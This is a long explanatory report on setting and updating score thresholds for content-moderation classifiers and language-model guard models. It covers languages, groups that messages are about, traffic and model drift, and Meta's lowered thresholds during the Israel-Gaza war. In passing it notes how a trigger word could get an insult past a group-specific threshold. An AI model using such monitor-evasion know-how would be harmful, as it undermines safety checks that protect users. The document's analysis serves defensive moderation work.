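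In the invented context A, benign scores follow N(0,1), harmful scores follow N(2,1), and 10% of messages are harmful. With calibrated probabilities, a confidence threshold of 0.9 flags messages that score at least 3.2 and passes those that score at most 1.0. The system then decides 79% of messages automatically and gets only 2% of them wrong, easily meeting a 95% accuracy target. But of the harmful messages, it passes 16%, flags only 12%, and leaves the rest to reviewers.

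At lower prevalence, an accuracy target becomes almost meaningless, as it was for Finley's tornado forecasts. If 1% of messages are harmful, a system that passes every message meets a 95% accuracy target with full coverage, even though its Youden index is zero.

The two studies also don't establish whether an operator should raise or lower a harm threshold. If a guard is overconfident in Swahili, its confident mistakes could be missed threats, wrongly flagged jokes or both. An operator would lower the threshold on the harm score to miss fewer threats, or raise it to flag fewer jokes. The general pattern probably does carry over, with scores meaning different things in different languages and classifiers often ranking answers worse outside English.

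A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers would collect a guard model's scores for harmful and benign messages written by native speakers of each language. They would use half of the messages to set a global threshold, a separate Youden cut-point for each language, and thresholds on calibrated probabilities, then compare sensitivity, specificity and misclassification cost on the other half. Public guard models exist, so the main expense would be labelling the messages.

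### Groups that messages are about

Differences between social groups are harder to correct than differences between languages, because a message can be about a group without coming from one of its members. In a 2024 audit of five commercial moderation services, Hartmann and colleagues replaced a term for a majority group with one for a minority in otherwise identical sentences and compared the scores. Terms for most minorities raised the score, and "gay" raised it most, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that increase, a neutral sentence that scored 0.30 about straight people would score 0.54 about gay people, enough to cross a threshold of 0.5.

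In most of the tests, terms for Latinos instead lowered the score slightly compared with terms for white people. So using a higher threshold for every minority would be wrong for some of them.

A higher threshold for messages that mention gay people would correct the average shift. But the services also missed a lot of coded hate against LGBTQ people, and a higher threshold would let more of it through. Anyone could also easily get an insult past the classifier more often by adding a word that triggers the higher threshold.

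Some services ranked messages about particular groups so badly that no threshold would have helped. Hartmann and colleagues tested Google's service on 400 texts about Jewish people from ToxiGen, a partly machine-generated dataset of implicit hate speech. Half of the texts were hateful, but the service flagged 385. In a test that mixed texts about Jewish people with an equal number from the whole dataset, its AUC was 49%, no better than guessing. On the same kind of test, OpenAI's service had an AUC between 82% and 93% for all eight groups in the audit, so switching services would have helped much more than adjusting Google's threshold.

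Error rates also varied greatly with the kind of text. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged hardly any benign texts but missed three-quarters of the hateful ones. On HateXplain, a collection of short, explicit posts, it flagged 42.3% of the benign texts and missed 20.6% of the hateful ones. Its Youden index on ToxiGen was 0.23. If the scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal variance, its AUC there would imply a maximum index of about 0.50, so a lower threshold could have roughly doubled the index.

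On HateXplain there was less room for improvement because the AUC was only 70%. Still, if one product attracts blunt abuse and another attracts veiled insults, an operator might gain as much from setting thresholds by product as from setting them by language.

### Guard models trained in many languages

Developers can also try to avoid the need for separate thresholds by training a guard on many languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that training only in English left the guard much more likely to miss harmful prompts in translation. When translations of only the harmful prompts were added, the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

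A separate threshold for Chinese wouldn't have fixed that, because harmless sentences already scored near the top of the scale. The developers instead translated both harmful prompts and harmless ones on the same topics, so that language no longer predicted the label. The finished guard has a separate threshold for each category of harm but not for each language. The smaller version reached an average F1 of 90.9% across seven benchmarks, though this average doesn't measure whether its thresholds suit all 46 languages.

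*IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives results by language for a guard trained on English and ten South Asian languages. It also tests the guard on six languages that weren't in the training data.

| Languages | F1 on users' prompts |
|---|---|
| In the training data | English 0.891, Hindi 0.887, Gujarati 0.886, Marathi 0.886, Telugu 0.881, Punjabi 0.880, Kannada 0.880, Bengali 0.878, Urdu 0.874, Malayalam 0.874, Tamil 0.872 |
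| Not in the training data | Nepali 0.839, Assamese 0.829, Maithili 0.806, Sanskrit 0.791, Dogri 0.769, Konkani 0.753 |

Among the trained languages, the largest gap with English is 0.019. For Konkani, which had no training data, the gap is 0.138. This suggests that multilingual training can remove most of the difference, at least on tests like these. However, Bramhecha and colleagues produced most of the non-English text with Google Translate, and Du and colleagues' findings suggest that results on text written by native speakers could be worse.

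Similar F1 scores also don't imply similar false-positive rates, since one language could have more false alarms and another more misses. Bramhecha and colleagues report that the guard flagged none of the safe prompts in XSTest, which combines harmful prompts with innocent ones that sound dangerous. But their percentages fit a test in which only one of 450 prompts counted as safe, so this result is very weak evidence about false alarms. The guard also outputs its verdict as a word, not a score. To change its threshold, an operator would first have to extract the probability that the model assigned to that word.

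Training takes far more data than setting a threshold. Du and colleagues trained models on 24,000 items, replacing some of the English items with Tamil ones. With no Tamil items, a model built on Qwen3.8 was 19.6 points less accurate in Tamil than in English. The gap was 13.9 points with 2,000 Tamil items and 11.9 with 8,000. For models built on Gemma 4, the gap was only about 5 points without Tamil data, and adding Tamil data did not narrow it.

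Adding English toxicity examples to the Qwen model's training left its accuracy on Tamil toxicity at about 50%, whereas adding English examples of mathematics and tool use considerably improved those skills in Tamil.

Training on every language can also make coverage more equal but increase errors. Yao and colleagues tested an older, smaller classifier trained on voice-assistant requests in all 51 languages. Among requests that it understood in both English and the other language, its coverage was only 1.8 points higher in English, compared with 9 to 12 points for the commercial services. But its error rate on automatic answers reached 13.9% in Khmer, its worst language, while none of the commercial services exceeded 8.2% in any language.

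## Thresholds when user traffic or the model changes

An operator fits a language's threshold using past messages and the current model. Afterwards, harmful messages may become rarer or more common, the kinds of benign messages may change, or someone may replace the scoring model. Each change affects the three rules differently.

This example again uses context A, where benign scores follow N(0,1), harmful scores follow N(2,1) and 10% of messages are harmful. The cost-based rule treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The table gives the correct raw threshold under each rule before any change and after each change separately.

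| Situation | Youden cut-point | Cost-based threshold | 1% false-positive budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 | 0.95 | 2.33 |
| Prevalence falls to 2% | 1.00 | 1.79 | 2.33 |
| Benign scores rise by 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 2.83 |
| A new model raises every score by 1 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 3.33 |

A fall in prevalence moves only the cost-based threshold, because the other two rules depend on how scores are spread within each class. When benign messages score 0.5 higher, all three thresholds have to rise. The budget-based threshold rises by 0.5, and the Youden cut-point rises by 0.25 because it lies midway between the two classes. Prevalence and benign scores often change together. A riot, for example, brings more threats and also more innocent posts about violence.

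### When harm becomes rarer or more common

If the operator doesn't notice that prevalence has fallen to 2% and keeps the cost-based threshold at 0.95, the cost is about 1,980 units per 10,000 messages, compared with 1,190 at the correct threshold of 1.79.

The other two thresholds stay the same, but their consequences change. Using the Youden cut-point now means treating a miss as being as bad as 49 false alarms, up from nine. An operator who chose it because nine seemed about right has to reconsider. The budget threshold still flags 1% of benign messages, but 43% of flagged messages are now harmful, down from 81%.

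The cost-based threshold is fairly easy to correct if only prevalence has changed. The operator multiplies each message's odds of harm by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old (here 0.18), then applies the same probability threshold as before. This requires an estimate of the new prevalence but no new labels for the scores.

The share of traffic that the system flags can provide that estimate. If *y* is the flagged share, rearranging the formula that Collot and colleagues use for AI judges gives

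π = [*y* − (1 − Sp)] / (Se + Sp − 1).

The denominator is largest at the Youden cut-point, so that is a good place to measure the flagged share. In context A, the Youden cut-point flags 22.7% of messages at 10% prevalence and 17.2% at 2%. But the flagged share would also fall to 17.2% if prevalence stayed at 10% and benign scores dropped by 0.29. The flagged share alone can't distinguish a fall in prevalence from a drop in benign scores, so somebody should read a random sample of messages before changing the threshold.

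Reweighting can also reduce coverage a lot. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on classifiers that identify what a user is asking for and accept only their more confident answers. The target was for 90% of accepted answers to be correct, but only 75.3% were when the researchers raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%.

Reweighting the old labelled examples to match the new mix of requests restored accuracy on accepted requests to 93.5%, but the system then accepted only 45.5% of requests. These weights were calculated from the exact new mix, which an operator wouldn't know. With estimated weights, the system accepted 68.7% of requests and got 86.7% of those right, which misses the target.

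### When benign messages change

Benign messages change when a product attracts new users or adds a feature, so a threshold set on earlier messages may no longer fit. The same mismatch can occur when an operator sets a threshold on a clean dataset and then uses it on real traffic.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured this for four detectors that look for signs of harmful prompts inside a language model. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to 500 benign prompts from real users, taken from ToxicChat. The table gives the share of the ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged on each of the four language models.

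| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

On Llama-2, MTK's false-positive rate on other Dolly prompts was close to 5%, so testing on more Dolly data would not have revealed the problem. Chance explains little of it, because a threshold set on only 200 prompts to give a 5% rate could easily give up to about 9%, but most of the rates are higher than that. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat also did better than those set on Dolly.

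The cause seems to be that Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts, which makes the threshold too low. The gap is probably wider for MTK and the linear probe because they had used other Dolly prompts as examples of benign text.

When Tehabsim and colleagues reset MTK's threshold on real users' prompts, MTK flagged 3.2% to 5.4% of new user prompts. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, a second collection of real prompts, than from Dolly to either. An operator with no traffic of its own yet should therefore use benign messages from a similar live service if it can.

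A threshold that produces no false positives in testing can still produce them on new tasks. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents whose threshold flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from either of two models in testing. On new legitimate tasks, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. The wording of the requests and the format of the source material had both changed, so either change could have caused the increase.

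Unfamiliar formats can instead make a guard model leave too many cases undecided. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard on prompts, replies, conversations and logs of AI agents' actions. They chose a confidence threshold at which the guard decided at least 80% of the cases in a development set, then applied it to three new benchmarks. These benchmarks used a different log format or required the guard to apply a policy supplied with each case.

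A version trained without the method's calibration step decided only 34% to 42% of these cases. It would have sent at least 580 of every 1,000 cases to a reviewer or a stronger model, compared with at most 200 with the calibration step. It did better on the cases it decided because those were mainly the easy ones.

The full version still decided 73% to 78%. Its training penalises confidence that doesn't match how reliably the guard judges the same case in other formats, and penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. When Pham and colleagues used temperature scaling instead, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the new benchmarks was 12 to 22 percentage points, compared with 6 to 10 for the full version. A cost-based threshold may therefore not suit a new format, even if the guard's confidence scores were calibrated on old traffic.

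Resetting a threshold also can't recover all the lost performance. If benign scores in context A rise by 0.5, the old Youden cut-point flags 31% of benign messages instead of 16%, and the index falls from 0.683 to 0.533. Moving to the new cut-point raises the index by only 0.014, because the two classes now overlap more. The old budget threshold now flags 3.4% of benign messages instead of 1%, and restoring the 1% rate lowers sensitivity from 37% to 20%.

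### When the model changes

If a new model raises every score in context A by one unit, the ranking of messages there stays the same, so the AUC stays at 92%. But the old Youden cut-point now flags half of benign messages, and the old budget threshold flags 9% of them.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that ordinary updates can have effects of this size. They studied probes, small classifiers that score a prompt from a language model's internal activity. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the language model with a later version without changing the probe or its threshold.

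In the worst of 18 tests, the update replaced a base version of Mistral-7B, trained to continue text, with the version trained to follow instructions. The probe's sensitivity rose from 40% to 79%, but its false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, so it flagged more harmful prompts and far more innocent ones. The AUC fell by 0.0058, and no test changed it by more than that.

A later Mistral update had the opposite effect, lowering the false-positive rate to about a twentieth of its earlier level and sensitivity from 74% to 37%. An operator who monitored only the AUC would have missed both changes.

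Some updates did less damage. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, where most updates turned a base model into an instruction-following one. In the other nine, where most updates were to models that already followed instructions, the rate at least doubled in two, fell by more than half in one, and stayed within a factor of two in six. The second group is probably closer to what a moderation team would face. But the two groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in results.

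The threshold is easy to reset if the operator has kept the benign prompts used to set it. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 of them through the updated model and set the new threshold at the score that 1% of them reached. In the first nine tests, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%, without any new labels. It didn't always restore sensitivity. After the worst update, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, compared with 40% originally.

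Stored prompts can also help decide whether to reset a threshold. Shire and Kim estimated each new false-positive rate from the average and spread of the stored prompts' scores. Across 156 comparisons at different layers of the models, these estimates flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on the AUC flagged 2% of them. The estimates also flagged 10% of the cases in which the rate had changed less.

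An operator without stored prompts might adjust the threshold to keep flagging the same percentage of live traffic. This worked when the prevalence of harmful prompts stayed the same. But when prevalence rose from 1% to 5% during the update, the extra harmful prompts made up most of the flagged traffic and pushed the threshold too high, so the probes caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

Operators who use somebody else's classifier don't control when its model changes. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, toxicity scores from the Perspective API generally fell over time, so an unchanged threshold would have become more lenient. Jigsaw won't offer direct migration support when Perspective closes, but customers who have kept labelled messages can run them through a replacement classifier to find new thresholds.

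*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes that developers convert each new model's scores to a fixed scale based on false-positive rates. In every release, 1% of benign messages then score at least 0.3 and 0.1% score at least 0.5, so operators can keep their thresholds when the model changes. The developer fits a new conversion for each release, using only benign messages.

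On card-fraud data, thresholds set to flag 1% and 0.1% of legitimate transactions flagged 1.02% and 0.10% of 139,315 new ones. This test covered one model rather than a series of releases. The approach also needs scores that vary, so it would help little with a reasoning guard like the one Na tested.

Re-scoring also works for a Youden cut-point if the operator has kept labelled harmful messages from each context, but those messages may no longer resemble current ones. Berlin argues that in security work, malicious inputs change quickly while benign ones stay comparatively stable. If that is also true of abuse, a stored collection of benign messages will stay useful longer than a collection of harmful ones.

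### When the same score means something else

If an innocent phrase becomes a coded insult, messages that contain it look the same as before and get the same scores, but more of them are harmful. Unlabelled traffic doesn't show this change, so reweighting can't correct for it.

Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning some of their classifiers' confident correct answers into errors. When they changed 5% of these answers, new labels brought accuracy among accepted answers back to 91.3%, but the system accepted only about half of all requests. At 10%, it could no longer meet the target and accepted nothing. The monitor, which obtained labels for 5% of traffic, had detected a 2.5% change in only 11.3% of cases after 2,000 probes. These were routing errors, but a moderation team that waits for spot checks to reveal a new insult would probably also detect it late.

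Sometimes the thresholds don't need to change even though the system has become much worse. If a quarter of the harmful messages in context A start to score like benign ones, the Youden cut-point stays at 1 and the budget threshold at 2.33. But sensitivity falls from 84% to 67% at the Youden cut-point and from 37% to 28% at the budget threshold. Re-estimating the budget threshold from benign messages would not reveal the drop in sensitivity.

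### Keeping fifty contexts up to date

Suppose an operator has 50 contexts, each with 1% prevalence and scores like those in context A, and updates every threshold once a quarter. The number of messages people must label depends on the rule and what has changed.

| Job | Labels per context | Labels per quarter | Labels per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-score stored messages after a model update | 0 | 0 | 0 |
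| Set a 1% false-positive budget on new traffic | 88 | 4,400 | 17,600 |
| Estimate prevalence for a cost-based threshold | 1,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Find a Youden cut-point on new traffic | 10,000 | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |

Berlin's planning formula gives about 6,400 benign messages per context to keep the rate between 0.75% and 1.25% when the target is 1%. Reviewers can start with the highest-scoring message, work down, and stop after 64 benign messages, by which point they will also have read about 24 harmful ones.

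The estimate of prevalence is rougher. A random sample of 1,000 messages contains about ten harmful ones, give or take three, and that margin of error moves the raw threshold by about 0.16. A sample of this size is enough if only prevalence has changed. Otherwise the operator has to refit the conversion from scores to probabilities, which takes more harmful examples.

Estimating the Youden cut-point requires harmful messages from every context. To find 100 in one context by random sampling, reviewers must read about 10,000 messages. At 30 seconds each, that is nearly 4,200 hours a quarter for all 50 contexts, compared with 37 hours for the budget. The result is also less precise. With a direct search, the typical error in the cut-point would be about 0.18, so the false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 21%.

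Searching for harmful messages only among the high scores would reduce the reading but set the cut-point too high. A team could instead sample high scores more heavily and correct for this with weights, although low-scoring harmful messages would still take many hours to find. A model that assumes normally distributed scores would give a more precise cut-point from the same 100 messages, if that assumption holds.

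Updating thresholds frequently isn't always worth the effort. When benign scores in context A rise by 0.5, the Youden cut-point moves by 0.25, but a new search for it typically has an error of about 0.20. On average, the half million labels would raise the index by only about 0.005, although they would also lower the false-positive rate from 31% to about 23%. After a model update that moved every score by one unit, a new cut-point would raise the index by about 0.2, and stored messages might be enough to find it. It therefore makes sense to check stored messages after every update and pay for new labels only where the rates have clearly changed.

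The low budget figure covers only false alarms. Checking sensitivity as well would require reading about 5,000 random messages in each context to find even 50 harmful examples.

Formal guarantees add to the labeling work. Priye and colleagues calculate how many accepted answers an operator must label to certify that no more than 10% are wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, a single group needs 179 labels for an 80% chance of passing. With 50 groups, each needs 450 because the operator wants all the guarantees to hold at once, which brings the total to 22,500 labels a quarter. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 labels, or about 670,000 in total.

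Using fewer contexts reduces all of these problems. In a test on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, Priye and colleagues' moderation system could decide 97% of comments automatically under one guarantee of 90% accuracy, but 85% under five separate guarantees. They also looked for the best ways to merge small groups, and warned against merging groups that need to stay separate for legal or fairness reasons. Merging two languages with similar scores would require fewer labels, but the operator would need to check that the shared threshold still works for the smaller language group.

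## Who sets the threshold and who bears the errors

Somebody has to choose the cost ratio, the error budget or the index, and the people whose messages the system wrongly removes rarely have a say. In the best-documented example, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lowered its removal thresholds for one region at the start of the war between Israel and Hamas.

### Lower thresholds for Israel and Gaza

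After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, violent and graphic posts surged on Meta's platforms. Meta responded by lowering the confidence its classifiers needed to remove a post automatically. The lower threshold applied to content originating in Israel and Gaza in all languages, so it depended on location. The Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, says the change affected the policies on violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment.

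According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, Meta did this to put safety first. Fewer violating posts would escape detection, particularly where human reviewers were scarce, but the system would also remove more innocent posts about the conflict. Meta intended the change to be temporary, yet it had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December, nine weeks after the attack.

The decision concerns an Instagram video showing dead or injured people, including children, on the ground after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's system removed it under a rule against showing internal organs. The user appealed, and the system rejected the appeal automatically because the classifiers had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules. Meta reconsidered only after the Board selected the case. Meta then couldn't tell whether the video showed internal organs,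 but said that even if it did, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness.

The Board wrote that the lower threshold "may have" made this error more likely. But if the classifiers gave the video a very high score, it might have been removed under the old threshold too. Human review of the appeal would probably have helped more, since the exception depended on why the user had posted the video.

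The Oversight Board overturned another removal in its *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* decision. A user had posted a video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her, and urged people to watch it to understand the attack. Facebook removed the video because it matched one in a bank of banned footage. At the time, Meta's rules prohibited all footage of the moment of such an attack on visible victims, even when users shared it to condemn the attack. The removal therefore followed the rule in force and did not involve a classifier threshold.

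Both posts should have been available, in the Board's view, but neither case measures how many errors the lower thresholds caused.

### The reported figures for comments

*Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a Wall Street Journal story, describes a related change in which managers tightened the filters on Instagram comments across the region, then again only for the Palestinian territories. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* gives the Journal's numbers. Meta first lowered the threshold from 80% to 40%. That worked in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, so Meta lowered the threshold there to 25%. A spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules and that the lower threshold was needed to match the results in other regions.

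Some employees objected. According to the BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*, an engineer warned in internal messages that tougher moderation of Palestinians' comments could be "introducing a new bias into the system". Meta confirmed the measure to the BBC and said a "spike in hateful content" had made it necessary. The percentages apply only to comments, and the thresholds for removing posts may have differed.

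### What Meta has said since

Meta said it would give no further updates on the two cases because the Board had made no recommendations, PBS reported. Sissons (2024), in *Meta replies to UN Working Group on business & human rights letter*, later listed the threshold changes among Meta's temporary safety measures and acknowledged that such measures can limit harmless or even helpful content. Meta (2024) acknowledged the same of lower thresholds in its human rights report for 2023, and disclosed that it had lowered the threshold for keeping borderline posts, such as graphic images, out of recommendations. In December 2024 the company told the BBC that it had reversed the policy changes from the start of the war, but didn't say when.

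The following month Meta moved in the opposite direction worldwide. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said its filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). The Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing its wider package of changes "hastily", according to The Guardian's *Meta ‘hastily’ changed moderation policy with little regard to impact* (2025).

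Meta (2026) confirms that its systems now generally need much more confidence to remove content, and that it waits for users' reports before acting on less severe violations. It may still search proactively for hateful conduct in countries in crisis, as it did in Libya in 2025. Turning this search off in other countries has the same effect as setting the threshold above every score until somebody reports a post. Meta therefore still treats countries differently, although it doesn't appear to have published its thresholds.

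### Which rule the change resembles

A surge in violating posts raises prevalence if innocent posts increase more slowly. If nothing else changes, only the cost-based rule then lowers the raw threshold, as Meta did.

Meta's other reasons also fit that rule. Putting safety first means giving more weight to misses. A shortage of reviewers makes misses more likely to do harm, because a doubtful post that would have gone to a reviewer stays up unless the system removes it. Meta also withheld some penalties that normally follow a removal, which makes a false alarm less harmful.

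However, benign posts also change in a war. The Board points out that people share more graphic footage to document abuses, and a classifier is likely to score such footage highly. Suppose prevalence in context A rises from 2% to 10% and the scores of benign posts rise by 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cost-based threshold still falls, from 1.79 to 1.18, but the Youden cut-point and the threshold for a false-positive budget rise. An operator using either of the last two rules would have raised the threshold when Meta lowered it.

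The figures for comments allow a rough calculation of what Meta's change implied. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, a threshold of 80% treats a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss, while a threshold of 25% treats a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm. That is a twelvefold change in their relative weight. (From 80% to 40%, the change is sixfold.)

But Meta may not have changed how it weighs false positives against false negatives. If the scores were calibrated before the war and nobody recalibrated them, a twelvefold rise in the odds of harm would justify the same cut. The odds would rise that much if the harmful share of comments went from 1% to about 11%. Ynetnews mentions a five- to tenfold increase in comments, but the harmful share could have stayed the same. Without labelled comments, it is impossible to tell whether the weighting or the harmful share changed.

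Meta's stated aim of matching results in other regions suggests another rule. The company may have wanted the same share of harmful comments to remain visible everywhere. Suppose 5% of comments are harmful in one region and 10% in another, with scores as in context A before the war, and the operator uses a threshold of 2 in the first region.

| Region and rule | Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Harmful share of comments left up |
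|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% harmful | 2.00 | 50% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 10% harmful, same threshold | 2.00 | 50% | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| 10% harmful, same cost ratio | 1.63 | 65% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| 10% harmful, same share left up | 1.21 | 79% | 11.3% | 2.6% |

Matching the share left up requires a much lower threshold than keeping the cost ratio the same, and amounts to treating a miss as 2.3 times as bad in the second region as in the first. This might be defensible if readers in the second region were in more danger, but Meta's threshold depended on where a comment came from, so many of the readers it protected may have lived elsewhere.

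### Checking the size of the cut

The change affected only comments that scored between the old and new thresholds, so those are the ones to label. Reviewers who know the local dialect could read a random sample of 200 comments that scored just above 25%, which is enough to distinguish a violation rate of 25% from one of 5%. If about 50 of them broke the rules, the scores in that range would be accurate. If only ten did, the system would be removing 19 innocent comments for every harmful one at that score, which makes sense only if a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

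Meta would also have to say how bad it considers each type of mistake, because that can't be determined from labels. It would need to repeat the sampling as the war went on, since a threshold that suited October might have been far too low by December.

Data on appeals would be an easier but weaker check. The Board has asked Meta to publish the number of automated removals under each policy and the share that human reviewers later reverse. The reversal rate would leave out everyone who doesn't appeal. If a classifier also rejects appeals, as in the Al-Shifa case, many errors never reach a reviewer and the rate understates them. Appeals against removals also provide no information about harmful comments the system missed.

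### Unequal errors

The most obvious objection to letting the threshold depend on context is that people in places with a lower threshold face more wrongful removals. In the last row of the table, an innocent commenter is about five times as likely to lose a comment as one in the first region, only because more people around them break the rules. The Board holds that restrictions on expression must not discriminate by nationality, ethnicity, religion or opinion, and a threshold based on place can easily come close to such discrimination.

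It is hard to establish how unequal Meta's errors were. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of what it describes as censorship, from more than 60 countries, but notes that they aren't necessarily representative. Even a representative collection of complaints couldn't give an error rate, because it wouldn't count the innocent posts that stayed up.

The BBC compared engagement with news organisations' Facebook pages in the years before and after the attack. Engagement fell by 77% for 20 Palestinian organisations, rose by 37% for 20 Israeli ones, and nearly doubled for 30 Arabic-language ones based elsewhere. The lower threshold for excluding graphic posts from recommendations may explain some of this. But engagement doesn't measure wrongful removals, and Meta said pages posting only about the war were more likely to be affected.

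Defenders of separate thresholds can reply that a shared raw threshold also distributes errors unequally. In the earlier example, a shared threshold flagged 31% of benign messages in context B and 7% in context A. L'Orient Today's summary of *The Guardian*'s reporting describes a review that Meta commissioned of its moderation in 2021, two years before it lowered the thresholds for the war. Meta's systems had flagged Arabic content at a "significantly higher" rate than Hebrew content. A higher flagging rate could reflect more violations, but the Board quotes the review as finding unintentional bias with different effects on Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users.

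That bias came partly from thresholds and partly from a missing classifier. Meta built a classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew only after the review, as Sissons describes, so before then it had no threshold to adjust for that speech.

An operator can also reduce the harm of a low threshold by choosing a milder action. The Board argued that a warning screen is often a proportionate response to graphic footage, because adults can still choose to watch it. A system could add a screen at a low threshold and reserve removal for a much higher one. However, the Board objected to Meta's practice of not recommending screened posts that raise awareness of abuses, because this limits how many people see them.

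### When the system gets the context wrong

An operator often has to infer a user's context and can infer it wrongly. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's tools had trouble with Palestinian Arabic. In an update on Israel and Palestine, Meta (2024) concluded that routing Arabic content by dialect would make its moderation more precise, but it was still working on the routing nearly a year after the attack.

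In contexts A and B, separate thresholds do better on average than a shared one as long as the system assigns fewer than about 28% of messages to the wrong context. Separate Youden cut-points gave an index of 0.683, compared with 0.625 for a shared threshold. A message assigned to the wrong context gets the other context's cut-point, which gives an index of only 0.477.

The average doesn't show how errors affect the people the system assigns to the wrong context. When the system mistakes someone in B for someone in A, it flags half of their benign messages, compared with 16% at the right threshold. If it makes this mistake mostly with speakers of one dialect or one group of migrants, that group receives most of the extra false flags. An operator who isn't sure of a user's context can use a threshold between the two.

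Some users can also change the context they appear in, which weakens any threshold that depends on it.

### What operators could disclose

If operators published error rates, outsiders could check whether a context-dependent threshold affects people as the operator intends. For each place or language, an operator could report the false-positive rate, the sensitivity and the estimated prevalence, all from a random sample. A sample with 500 benign comments from each region would easily be enough to distinguish a false-positive rate of 2% from one of 11%, though estimating sensitivity would take many more comments.

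The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires very large online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, broken down by official language of the member states. Arabic and Hebrew aren't official languages of any member state, so this duty wouldn't have covered most of the speech that Meta's change affected. A breakdown by language would also combine comments from Gaza with comments in the same language from countries where the threshold hadn't changed.

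Meta's disclosures have mostly covered things other than classifier score thresholds. For example, Meta says its Transparency Center explains the thresholds for account-level enforcement, which determine when users are penalized. An operator might reasonably keep exact score thresholds private to avoid helping people evade them, but that is a much weaker reason for withholding error rates.

The Board also wants users to know when exceptional rules begin and end. In the Hostages decision, it complained that Meta's crisis measures looked improvised and that the public couldn't tell what would end them. Meta began allowing hostage videos from some accounts around 20 October, extended this to everyone on 16 November, and announced it only on 5 December. The same criticism applies to the thresholds, so a temporary threshold should probably have an expiry date and lapse then unless the operator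 has recent data that justify keeping it.

### A different threshold or a different rule

A different threshold is easily confused with a different rule about which messages are harmful. If a classifier were perfect, it would score every harmful message above every benign one. Moving the threshold within the gap between the two classes would then change no decisions, although changing the rule still would.

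Meta's ban on hostage videos and the exception that replaced it were both rules. Meta also designated Brazil a temporary high-risk location shortly before the 2022 election, and removed calls to bring weapons or to enter government buildings by force. Meta has publicly described this rule, which applied to one place and period.

The Intercept (2022) reported that moderators had internal guidance to leave up graphic images from the war in Ukraine that they would normally have removed, and it found no such exception for Palestinian victims of Israeli violence. If that is right, equal error rates wouldn't have meant equal treatment, because removing the same kind of image would have counted as an error in one place and as correct in the other.

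A change of rule also makes old labels unreliable, so the operator has to estimate the threshold again under any of the three methods.

### Communities that define harm differently

Separate thresholds work when communities differ only in how strict they are, but not when they would rank messages differently by harm. Suppose a classifier scores a crude insult at 0.8 and a post revealing someone's home address at 0.4. A support group that bans both can use a threshold of 0.4, and a forum that bans only the insult can use 0.8. But no threshold works for a debating club that tolerates the insult and bans the address, because any threshold that flags the address also flags the insult.

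For this reason, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) argue in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* that a single learned boundary is an incomplete target. They tested models that read rules in plain language and return a choice or a probability. In one test, the models judged pairs of Reddit comments, one of which broke a specific rule of its community. The models had to name the broken rule or recognise that a comment complied.

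In six large communities, the better model, Jev, was right 52.7% of the time when it saw only the community's written rules and 65.1% when it also saw five similar past decisions from the same community. In a broader set of communities, past decisions raised its score from 48.4% to 53.6%, but a system that cleared every comment would have scored 50%. Past decisions seem to convey how a community interprets its rules, though the models are still far from applying those rules reliably.

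A model given this information still needs a threshold. When the other model, Laya, was given past decisions on posts from the social network Bluesky, it got better at ranking unsafe posts above safe ones, raising its AUC from 66% to 72%. But the accuracy of its yes-or-no decisions fell from 62.2% to 50.5%. Its scores had evidently shifted, so an operator would have to find a new threshold to benefit from the better ranking.

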